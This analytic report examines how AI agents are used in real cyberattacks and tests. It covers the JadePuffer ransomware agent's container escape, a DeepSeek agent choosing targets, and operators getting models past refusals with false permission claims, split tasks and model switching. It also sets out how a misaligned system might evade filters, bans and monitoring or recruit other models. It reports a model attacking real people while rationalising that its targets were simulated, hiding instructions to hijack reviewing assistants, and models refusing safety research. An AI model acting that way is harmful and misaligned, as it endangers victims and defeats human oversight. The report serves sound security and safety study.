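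All this assumes that the operator wanted money. Walton thinks so, and blames the lost key and the missing payment address on an amateur who ran the model without checking either. In Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help*, the security company NCC Group leaves open whether the key was lost by mistake or on purpose. The article adds that the attack may have been a proof of concept. If the operator only wanted to see what the agent could do, losing the key didn't matter.

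Clark argues that the skill needed to run ransomware "has dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". The June attack supports this for breaking into neglected systems and wrecking them, but not for making a profit. If Walton is right, the agent made up for the operator's inability to hack but not for their failure to understand extortion. Researchers have separately tested whether agents can earn money in other ways.

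### The return in July

In July the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with better software. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, identifies the operator mainly by the email address in the ransom note, which hadn't changed. In June it was unclear whether the address was real or the model had invented it, but its reuse suggests that someone reads the email sent to it.

The agent now tried to install a finished program called ENCFORGE instead of improvising the encryption. The program targets about 180 types of file, including AI models and their training data. Clark estimates that rebuilding a single production model costs between $75,000 and $500,000, which gives a victim without backups a strong reason to pay.

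ENCFORGE also fixes the problem of the lost key. It encrypts the files with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key can reverse this, and the operator can keep it away from the victim's system. The new ransom note contains no Bitcoin address and tells victims to write for payment instructions. A victim who paid could recover their AI models if the operator had kept the private key and was willing to use it, although Clark's report describes ENCFORGE as built to destroy them. An operator who makes these changes probably wants to be paid, so the loss of the key in June was more likely a mistake, or a shortcut in a trial run, than the aim.

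Nobody outside the operation knows who corrected the mistake. Clark interprets the new program as a sign that the operator is investing in reusable tools. The operator may have read about the lost key in Sysdig's first report, in which case the people trying to stop the attacks caught the error. But the operator returned only days after the report, so the program may already have been in development. A person, a model or a commercial seller could have written it. The program now saves the key, so the agent no longer has to.

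The agent behaved much as it had in June. Its attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, so it tried to break out of the container, the sealed-off environment Langflow ran in, and start the program on the underlying machine. It wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, each fixing a fault in the one before. But the last script appears to copy ENCFORGE from the same folder where an earlier check had found nothing, and Clark's report doesn't explain how the program would have got there. The script was also supposed to count the files it had encrypted, but the report gives no count. Campus Technology nevertheless reports that the ransomware eventually ran.

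If the server was a decoy, it may have held no valuable models to encrypt. Sysdig had also just published a detailed account of what the agent did there. Neither the operator nor the agent seems to have realized that someone was watching.

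## The DeepSeek agent that chose its own targets

JadePuffer's operator apparently chose the victim, but a hacker in Zhuhai, China, left much of the work of choosing targets to an agent. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, published the case on July 30, 2026. The hacker uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers believe this person has no state backing.

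The hacker connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold that let the model run commands and take instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In the one session that Unit 42 reconstructed, the agent looked for systems to attack and broke into none of them. The hacker also attacked systems by hand, with more success, so the case allows a rough comparison between the agent and its operator.

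### The session of May 7

The agent started with Langflow, the tool JadePuffer had also used to get in. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a search engine for systems connected to the internet, and scanned them. One ran a vulnerable version, although the agent recorded three in its notes. The attack also needed particular settings, which the agent didn't find. It estimated the number of exploitable servers as "probably 0" and decided to look for a more widespread flaw.

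It then counted the installations of ten families of products and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for recent attack code, sorted by the number of stars users had given it. It chose n8n, a program for automating office work, which had a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The attack code for that flaw had 258 stars, which the agent took as a sign that attackers were using it widely. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems, 25,209 of them in China.

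The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and probed about 40. Most didn't respond, but three ran vulnerable versions. The agent then reread the attack code and noticed that the attack needed a web form that accepted files without a login. One of the three systems had forms, but they all required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems without finding an open form, and the recovered record ends there.

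IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes the agent as giving up at the first resistance. Unlike the agents that got stuck in hacking competitions, it moved on by itself. This was sensible, because an attacker who will accept any victim loses little by giving up on one that resists.

The agent made much the same mistake twice, however. Its attack on Langflow had failed because the servers lacked the settings the attack depended on. The agent then chose n8n for its severity score, its many installations and the popularity of the attack code, none of which shows how many systems have the settings the attack needs. It could have read the code to find out which settings were required before choosing.

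### How much the agent chose

The operator supplied the purpose, and the agent chose which product to attack and which systems running it to target. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the operator as sending one instruction and walking away. Unit 42 says only that it recovered no human input beyond the initial task. The operator may have followed the session on Telegram without typing anything, or sent messages that didn't survive. Even so, the agent recorded its reasons for dropping Langflow and picking n8n, and those notes are better evidence of who made a decision than Sysdig had for JadePuffer.

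It is less clear who decided to concentrate on China. That restriction excluded 96 percent of the n8n systems FOFA had found, and it could have come from the operator's instruction, the saved search procedure the agent used, or the agent itself. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team didn't know whether the targeting was intentional or "simply a random list".

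According to its notes, the agent chose products for how common and how easy to attack they were, not for who ran the systems or what they held. The victims would have been whoever had a vulnerable version and settings. The operator was more selective when working by hand. They attacked one Malaysian government body over several days, refined the attack, and later returned through a proxy, which hid where the traffic came from. The session shows that an agent can decide where to look for weak systems once someone wants to find them. It doesn't show an agent making a different kind of choice, such as picking out a ministry because of the secrets it holds.

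Unit 42 says the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high, because FOFA returns its counts just as quickly to a person, and a short script can check 40 version numbers. The agent mainly saved the operator the work of reading about flaws and deciding which to try, which would probably have taken hours or days.

### The operator's own attacks

Unit 42 found tools for attacks on seven products, and lists the agent as responsible for only two of them.

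| Product | Who carried out the attack | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | None |
| n8n | Agent | None |
| Citrix NetScaler (remote access) | Operator | Data taken from three organizations |
| Marimo (programming notebooks) | Operator | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat (web servers) | Operator | None, after attempts on nine servers |
| Windows VPN software | Operator | None, after attempts on three systems |
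| Palo Alto Networks login portal | Operator | None; the operator copied faulty attack code but apparently never ran it |

The operator carried out the three Citrix thefts by hand, and the figure of more than 460 targets covers both autonomous and manual attempts. In the session of May 7, the agent scanned 84 Langflow servers and sampled about 100 n8n systems, which is at most about 184 targets. Several accounts overstate the agent's role. IANS describes an autonomous campaign against 460 targets and attributes the Citrix thefts to the agent, and CybersecAsia gives a similar account.

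Unit 42's own summary adds to the confusion by saying the agent's research led to all seven sets of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* repeats this claim above a list that marks most of them as manual. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* correctly describes the 460 as a mixture, but counts only three successes and leaves out the 11 Marimo systems.

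The operator had 14 successes and the agent had none, but this is weak evidence that the operator was the better hacker. They worked on different flaws and targets, and for different lengths of time. The Malaysian attack alone appears to have lasted longer than the agent's session. Comparing success rates doesn't help much either. If the agent accounted for 184 of the 460 targets, the operator attacked about 280 and succeeded on 5 percent of them. At that rate, the agent would almost certainly have broken into at least one of 184 systems. But it found only four with a confirmed vulnerable version, and with a 5 percent chance on each, it would fail on all four 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

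The operator's comparable figure is unknown because nobody knows how many of their targets were vulnerable. The operator also deleted a file listing an unknown number of systems they had attacked in batches.

Even in the "manual" attacks, the operator used their own scanning programs and may have had AI help writing the attack code. They had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where they developed that code, and Unit 42 notes a correlation between those folders and the successful attacks. The chat logs are missing, so nobody can tell what, if anything, Codex contributed.

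A fairer test would give the agent and the operator the same flaw and the same list of systems. That would still leave out much of the operator's skill, which lies in choosing a flaw that works. The operator may have chosen better than the agent, or tried more flaws. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* says the operator turned to manual attacks after the agent's attempts failed, which would suggest that a person rescued a failed operation. But Unit 42 describes the manual attacks only as separate and doesn't establish which came first.

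Unit 42 also argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because only the settings on the targets stopped it. If one in 200 of the Chinese n8n systems had both a vulnerable version and an open form (about 126 systems), a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them 61 percent of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). The agent may have failed mostly because it looked at so few. Unit 42 thinks the operator let it narrow the list to save on computing, but an ordinary script could have checked far more systems with little computing. But open forms may instead be rare, in which case the margin wasn't narrow.

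Other attackers' agents have since succeeded where this one failed. In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that attackers had used Cairn, another open-source scaffold, to breach semiconductor, defense and civil society targets autonomously. Four days later, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described tools that succeed on their own but leave obvious traces.

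### What the operator had prepared

The single instruction on May 7 relied on a good deal of earlier work. The operator had set up:

- Search access: a script for querying FOFA, and an open-source add-on that turned requests in plain language into FOFA searches.
- Skills, which are saved instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task: the operator had added one for searching FOFA and another for a type of attack on web-based command lines. A third, for overriding a model's safety training, came with Hermes Agent.
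- Model accounts: direct access to DeepSeek and several other Chinese models, and access to Claude Code and Codex through an outside proxy service.
- A messaging channel: Telegram, through which the operator could give the agent orders from anywhere.

The operator had also changed the AI coding tools' settings to let them run commands without asking permission. Permission requests would have been approval points like those in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the operator had partly arranged their absence from the session in advance.

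The agent couldn't have done much without FOFA, which supplied its lists of systems and counts of installations. The skill for overriding safety training may have mattered less, since Unit 42 doesn't report that DeepSeek refused anything. Much of the rest was free software that the operator only had to connect.

The operator had already let a model make some judgments. They maintained 1DayNews, a program that collects reports of new software flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick the exploitable ones, and sends alerts through Telegram. On May 7, the agent made a similar selection but also acted on it.

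### Choosing a permissive model

The operator seems to have dealt with refusals mainly by using a model that rarely refused. Unit 42 infers that the operator probably chose DeepSeek, which it describes as having minimal safety controls, because of Western companies' safeguards.

OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 had shared its findings, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the campaign.

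There is no comparable evidence for Claude. The ten entries in the operator's Claude Code history are connection tests, checks on the model and one request to install software. None was a request for help with an attack, so Claude had nothing to refuse. CybersecAsia nevertheless reports that safety measures blocked malicious requests to both companies' models. UT Austin states that the operator used neither tool for attacks, but this can't be confirmed because the Codex logs are missing.

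The operator may have had other reasons to prefer DeepSeek. They already used it for 1DayNews and could connect to it directly, but connected to the Western tools through a proxy. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) takes this difference as a sign of which tool the operator trusted.

Whatever the reason, a person chose the model, and that choice affected every step of the session. The agent could switch from Langflow to n8n, but there is no evidence in the record that it could have replaced DeepSeek if DeepSeek had refused. A more cautious model might have stopped at the first attack command, and the operator would then have had to persuade it to continue or find another model.

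The operator still depended on a company after choosing DeepSeek, because they used its online service instead of running the model on their own machine. DeepSeek could in principle have closed the account, as OpenAI did. But the operator had other Chinese models ready, and DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download it and run it where no company can cut off access.

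### The exposed folder

The operation came to light because the agent shared the wrong folder. In response to a command on Telegram, it started a file server, a program that lets other computers download files. It ran the server from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 found access keys, attack scripts, target lists, a history of typed commands and logs of the agent's session.

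Paganini blames the attacker for this mistake, while Unit 42 blames the agent. Both may be partly right, depending on how clearly the operator's command specified the folder. The operator was otherwise careful, emptying folders of attack code after use and limiting the storage of Codex's responses. They evidently didn't notice what the agent was sharing, or noticed too late.

As with JadePuffer's lost key, the agent received no error message that might have led it to reconsider. A simple rule confining shared files to one folder would have prevented the leak, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

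Unit 42 concludes that the agent's autonomy directly caused the exposure. A person can also share the wrong folder, and the French-speaking data thief left a server open too. But a person working by hand would be very unlikely to leave a written explanation of why they gave up on Langflow, as the agent did.

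## What attackers' prompt logs show about refusals and persistence

The Zhuhai hacker seems to have avoided most refusals by choosing a permissive model. Other attackers argue with models that refuse. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of these arguments based on prompt logs, which record what a person asked a model to do and often how the model responded. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned Claude accounts, published two months earlier, covers far more people in much less detail.

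### Logs that attackers left behind

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save prompt logs on the user's own machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers accidentally exposed their logs online. The sample therefore leans toward careless people who used commercial tools, and it wouldn't include an attacker who ran a private model and deleted the history.

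Talos found that most of the attackers got models to comply, but it presents case studies and doesn't give a rate. People who gave up after one refusal probably left short logs with nothing worth writing up, in which case the study makes refusals look weaker than they are. Some of the records are also incomplete. One French-speaking operator collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, but Talos recovered only the instruction files and the results, so it couldn't see whether the model ever refused. Some of the operators may also have been legitimate security testers, who do much the same work for paying clients. Talos couldn't always tell them apart from criminals posing as testers.

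Most of the operators got past refusals with little effort, by claiming to have permission, splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces or switching to another model. Testers from the Government Accountability Office, a US watchdog agency, needed less than half a day to coax popular chatbots into planning bombings and attacks on the power grid, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). A model usually cannot check who is asking, and Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because people who look for software flaws for a living make the same requests as attackers.

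### The operator who kept arguing

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. One operator in the Talos study asked a model to build tools for such attacks, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model wrote the software after the operator answered its question about the target. The operator seemed to understand little of the code but knew what it was supposed to do, and complained whenever it didn't work.

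Those complaints revealed that the software was meant to control a large number of Android televisions. Talos estimates that the operator already controlled nearly 2,000. The model started to object, more strongly as the conversation went on. The operator kept insisting that the televisions were virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and that the traffic was only a simulation.

By then the model had already delivered the basic tools. Its objections still did some good, because the operator couldn't repair the software alone and had to persuade the model again for every fix. A skilled programmer could have continued from the unfinished code without the model, so refusals were a bigger obstacle for this operator than they would have been for an expert. The project continued mostly because the operator was stubborn. Talos thinks the operator could have begun making money from attacks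 if the model had kept cooperating, but doesn't establish that this happened.

### The mailer who noticed impossible figures

Another operator had tens of millions of email addresses, many of them old, and wanted to know which still worked. The operator planned to send a real message to each address, record which messages arrived and use the working addresses for later marketing.

The model objected at first that the recipients had never signed up with the sender and that a subject line about "your account" would mislead them. The operator replied that they were former users of the site. Talos found that the data contradicted this, since some of the lists came from unrelated companies. But the model accepted the operator's claim and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also explained away the other companies' names as labels for batches of data, which the operator hadn't suggested.

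From then on the model was both the main developer and the engineer who ran the servers. The operator's instructions could be as short as "u do it", and the model had to inspect the server, choose a method, make the changes and check them.

The operator contributed more when the results looked wrong. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, which is implausible for a list of old addresses. The operator noticed and made the model investigate its earlier work, at one point asking for a chronology of who had changed what, and when. Talos found that the model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its own changes had caused.

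This took no programming skill. Talos rates the operator as a novice or intermediate developer but an intermediate or advanced mail operator, who knew how email providers treat bulk senders and what delivery figures ought to look like. A simple program could also flag a delivery rate of 100 percent if someone had thought to include the rule. Noticing a fault wasn't always enough. The signatures that prove where an email comes from had a 0.0 percent pass rate in Google's checks throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited the mail it would accept.

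### What the 832 accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, selecting those with enough detail to classify. They matched summaries of each account's activity to MITRE's catalog of attack techniques. An account with one bad request and no further activity would be hard to classify, so the median of 16 techniques per account probably overstates the range of techniques a typical offender uses. The method also can't measure how often people gave up after a refusal or how many attacks worked.

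Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 percent) used Claude to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move through a compromised network. Some attackers surely still did the later stages themselves, though these figures don't show how many. According to ThreatDown, a security company's blog, intrusions have traditionally relied on people who know how to navigate a victim's systems, extract data and run an extortion campaign.

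But the missing 93.5 percent is a poor measure of human labor, because many of the malware writers may never have reached those stages. A program that steals passwords from a single computer is worth money even if no one explores a company's network, and 56 percent of the accounts used Claude to work on collecting data from infected machines. Once written, such a program runs without a model and largely without a person. Other writers may have sold their malware or failed to get it onto anyone's computer.

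People who did this work by hand may have done so more from habit than necessity. GTG-1002's operators had already handed much of it to Claude in September 2025, halfway through the study period. Over the full year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude in live operations.

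Better detection may explain part of the rise in accounts rated medium risk or higher, from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to improve a great deal at catching the riskier accounts in particular. The required improvement, relative to its success at catching the others, is:

(56 ÷ 44) ÷ (33 ÷ 67) ≈ 2.6

An increase by a factor of 2.6 within a year is possible, since investigators were looking for exactly these people, but it is large. The scoring method could also explain part of it, because up to 35 of the 100 points depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and what kind of access the person had. More capable models could therefore raise the scores even if their users behaved exactly as before.

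### How much the operator's skill mattered

Talos concludes that an operator's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. The novices in its sample built tools that worked, though not well, and couldn't improve them. One would-be bug hunter kept telling the model to "be creative" without suggesting where to look. Another operator, a junior security tester with less programming experience, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked.

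The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialized agents with 15 written playbooks. They had built their expertise into the software beforehand, and it could carry out an attack from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold in a victim's network without human action. The operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Guru and colleagues found a much weaker link between technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so sophistication accounted for about 8 percent of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Anthropic likewise wrote in its September report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

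The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different outcomes. Talos looked at how well the projects turned out, while the risk score measures how worrying an account's activity is. A novice who asks a strong model for something dangerous can therefore score highly and still fail. Low skill may no longer keep people from attempting serious attacks, but it may still make them more likely to fail.

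Neither measure of skill is very reliable. Talos inferred skill largely from the same logs and tools it used to judge the results, and a project that goes badly tends to make its author look incompetent. Guru and colleagues had Claude grade each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who types "u do it" could look like a beginner. The mailer was an expert or a beginner depending on whether the subject was email or code.

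### Carrying on from one session to the next

A model doesn't normally remember earlier conversations unless someone gives it a memory, but its human operator remembers them and usually still wants the same thing the next day. Several operators in the Talos study had used files to preserve some of this memory and purpose between conversations.

A fraudster who was probably Russian-speaking stored a claim of permission in the model's memory to avoid arguing the point again in each session. The French-speaking password collector used an instruction file to demand "maximum thoroughness" and kept a list of 121 kinds of command that the model could run without asking. A progress marker recorded that the operation had reached line 18,222,511 of its target list, so it could stop and resume from there. Anthropic also found operators of influence campaigns reusing doctrine files almost word for word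 across hundreds of sessions.

Files are more useful for preserving a plan than for revising it. When a model refused to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, a Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to get it to comply, then moved the work to an uncensored model. After guiding some of the probing, the operator let the agent work through a list of apps alone, and in at least one case it copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The refusal delayed the operator, but it might have ended the operation if the first agent had been alone with its instruction file.

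A Turkish-speaking operator wanted to automate more of the human work by running several AI workers continuously and sending them occasional orders over Telegram. Talos found no evidence that the system ever ran.

Some operators also encouraged the model during a session. In two long sessions, one assistant performed more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking operator who let it choose its methods but frequently encouraged it. Talos doesn't establish whether the assistant would have stopped sooner without the encouragement. A misaligned system would need something to start the next session and somewhere to keep its plans between sessions. Many companies would provide both, because they want their agents to resume work every day. If the system's aim came from training, it wouldn't need to store the aim, because every new session of the same model would start with it. A criminal has to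 supply theirs each time or write it down. The system's plans would be more exposed than its aim, because anyone who read the agent's notes might find them.

### Refusals when there is no human operator

All these operators wanted a model to do something it was reluctant to do. A misaligned system might also have some reluctance left over from safety training, but there would be nobody to persuade it.

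An autonomous AI system might, however, talk itself out of refusing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated repetitions, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The mailer's model had done something similar when it explained away the names of other companies, but only after a person had pushed it. Much of what people do to get past a refusal is supply an excuse, which models can evidently do for themselves.

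Refusals don't always serve the developer's purposes either. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found that two Claude models frequently refused to take part in safety research, although the researchers confirmed no sabotage. What a model refuses depends on its training, so a badly trained one could refuse legitimate instructions and follow harmful ones.

Filters, unlike refusals, are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of a model. Anthropic's newer filters can block a request for ransomware, for example, even if the model would have complied. A misaligned system running on a company's service would face the same filters as a criminal customer. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it disrupted up to August 2026, and it describes safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to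 do such work. That is encouraging, although attackers may also have lacked access to the models or escaped notice.

The model's own restraint failed in the British test, but the test can't show whether filters would have stopped the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the cyber safeguards the company puts on its general-release models were switched off.

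Filters also need exceptions, because defenders have to test their own systems. Anthropic lets approved security practitioners continue with work that it would otherwise restrict. A criminal has to lie or steal to use that exception, but a misaligned agent at an approved security firm would presumably have it from the start. The agent's claim to be authorized would be true until it went beyond its assignment.

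Monitoring and bans respond to misuse after it has begun. Anthropic's investigators find suspicious activity through automated detection, outside tips and public sources, then close the accounts involved. A person can return with a new account, a stolen key or another company's model. The Zhuhai hacker had other models ready when OpenAI disabled an account linked to the campaign. A ban would set back a misaligned AI system more than a criminal, because an agent running on the closed account stops unless it has already arranged to run somewhere else.

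An autonomous agent might be harder to spot than a criminal using a model, because its account would belong to an honest customer with an ordinary history, and most of its work might be what the customer had asked for. But the customer could notice that something was wrong, since they would have access to the agent's work and, unlike a criminal, every reason to object to the misuse.

Refusals would become an obstacle again if a misaligned system needed help from other models. It could then try what the human operators in the Talos study tried. They often needed only an unverified written claim of permission to get help, and a language model can write one as well as a person can. Some models asked for more, such as a link to a bug bounty program or a written agreement, which an agent would have to forge or find. The misaligned system could also give each helper only a small part of the job.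 None of the Hephaestus agents knew the whole mission, and Talos found little or no evidence that any of them objected.

Agents have already tried to influence other agents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent in the British test hid instructions meant to hijack AI coding assistants that might review its work. Another published its own login details so that agents running the same test could use them, and later left instructions for coordinating. Those agents are probably easier to recruit than an assistant from another developer, because copies of one model with the same assignment are likely to be reluctant about the same things. An assistant from another developer, working for someone else, has different training and filters, and the request passes through a second company's monitoring. A system could avoid these obstacles by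 downloading an uncensored model, as a human attacker can, but it would then need a computer to run it on.

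## Hacking tests with and without human help

Researchers can test what a human operator adds by giving agents the same task with and without help, because logs of a real attack can't show how it would have gone without the operator. Switching off safeguards or telling the model that the exercise is authorized largely removes refusals from the comparison, so researchers can see how much the operator's planning and checking matter.

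### Giving the agent a plan

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested how much a human plan helps AI models complete hacking tasks. They took 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text called a flag. For each task, they wrote a series of questions leading up to the flag, such as which file contains the login details. Eight models attempted every task twice, once with only the task description and once with the questions, given one at a time.

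With one attempt per task, the eight models together found 31 of 320 possible flags without the questions and 35 with them. GPT-4o improved from 12.5 to 17.5 percent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done best without help, fell from 17.5 to 15 percent. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-4o solved only two more tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one fewer.

The plan's questions helped more when the agents had three attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with four scaffolds each, and the questions raised the score in six of the eight combinations and lowered it in none. In the best combination, Claude's score rose from 20 to 27.5 percent. Without the questions, it solved no task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with them it solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes.

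The agents of 2024 therefore lacked more than the ability to plan. OpenAI's o1-preview got 47 percent of the steps right but found only 10 percent of the flags. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the attack even with guidance on which method to use.

The questions gave hints as well as breaking the task into steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. For example, asking which file contains a certain flaw reveals that the flaw exists. The agents also had up to 15 rounds of action for a whole task when working without the questions, but five rounds per question when working with them, so a task with five questions allowed 25. On the other hand, a fixed list of questions is a poor substitute for a human operator, who can change the plan when something fails.

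### Whole networks without a plan

Newer tests leave the planning to the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses to exploit. In one, called The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

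In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The same version of Claude also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newest results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI's joint study with a US government testing center, updated in August. The best American models completed The Last Ones in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts and averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17 steps and finished once.

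These results make a judgment from early 2026 out of date. As TechInformed reported, the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people, partly because they lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. An agent that completes 32 linked steps has almost certainly recovered from a few errors.

People still chose the target, gave the agent its first access to the network and disabled the American models' safeguards. They also built a network they knew an attacker could get through, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI and its American partner conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it and gives it initial access.

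AISI hasn't published a version of the test in which a person helps, so nobody knows how many of the failed runs could have succeeded with an operator's help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that an agent may stall because a step is technically too hard for it or because it loses track of a long plan. An operator with no hacking skill might help the agent keep track of the plan, but probably couldn't help it with a step that is too hard.

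When an attack fails, running it again may cost less than hiring an operator. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But researchers can reset a simulated network after each failure, while a real victim may have noticed the intruder and changed the passwords.

### What AI adds to people

Other experiments, called uplift studies, start with people and give some of them AI to measure how much it raises their performance. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that the research organization RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical training. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

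The participants attempted three complete attack chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant, so the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions, which may have taught or encouraged them enough to continue. Refusals slowed people down, as half of the AI users met at least one, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times.

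A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and otherwise helped only by dealing with frozen processes.

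Uplift is easy to confuse with the human contribution, but they are different quantities:

uplift = success of person with AI − success of person alone

human contribution = success of person with AI − success of AI alone

Uplift can be high even when the person contributes almost nothing beyond wanting the attack to happen. Suppose a novice succeeds 5 percent of the time alone, and an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time with or without the novice. The uplift is 75 points, but the human contribution is zero. If instead an expert succeeds 70 percent of the time alone, a weak model 10 percent, and the two together 80 percent, the uplift is only 10 points and the human contribution is 70.

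RAND's trial measured uplift from the chatbots of 2025, whose users still had to carry out much of the attack themselves. Measuring the human contribution would require leaving an agent completely alone, and the follow-up came close. But Sperisen and colleagues don't say how many attempts would have failed if nobody had dealt with the frozen processes. They also saw one model build on the progress another had left on a target, so not every attempt started from scratch. Subtracting one study's results from the other's wouldn't isolate the human contribution either, because both the models and the way people used them had changed.

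### An expert working with an autonomous system

RAND's challenges had known solutions. In *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, instead asks whether an AI system could invent new ways of attacking websites, and where a human expert would still help. The system he describes proposes techniques, tests them on live websites whose owners permit testing, turns the successful ones into working attacks, and uses each discovery to look for more.

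According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), the system read 138 technical specifications, generated 30,000 possible attacks and found about 700 vulnerable systems. It could do all this without human involvement.

Kettle also ran a small experiment on human guidance. He asked models for a technique that he had invented but never published, so they couldn't have read about it. A general question never produced it. A narrower question that ruled out one unhelpful answer produced it 5 percent of the time. When Kettle added the older method that had given him the idea as a hint, the success rate fell back to zero because the models fixated on the wrong part of that method. He repeated the test with newer models shortly before publication, and the hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 30 percent. Kettle doesn't say how many times he asked, but the results suggest that the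 value of human help depends on whether the model can use it.

Kettle concludes that a researcher adds the most when following up discoveries. He tried to automate that stage too, but the AI made small connections and struggled with the larger ones he could see. The project's most important discovery was a type of flaw found in many kinds of server. The AI suggested it, though only some of the time, and Kettle recognized its significance and confirmed it. He says that neither would have found it alone.

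His own account suggests that he was also needed elsewhere. At one point, two collaborators broke into a server that the system should already have found. Kettle wondered why it hadn't and discovered a bug in his testing software that spoiled every attack of a certain type. Once he fixed it, many attacks that the system had thought of months earlier succeeded. Nothing in the system had flagged the bug, and it might have run for months more without discovering that those attacks worked. Kettle didn't run a second copy of the system without his help for comparison, so his conclusion rests on one expert's experience in the field he knows best.

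### How long a task an agent can complete

Longer attacks give an agent more chances to go wrong. The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR developed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete with 50 percent probability. The horizon measures difficulty, not the agent's working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

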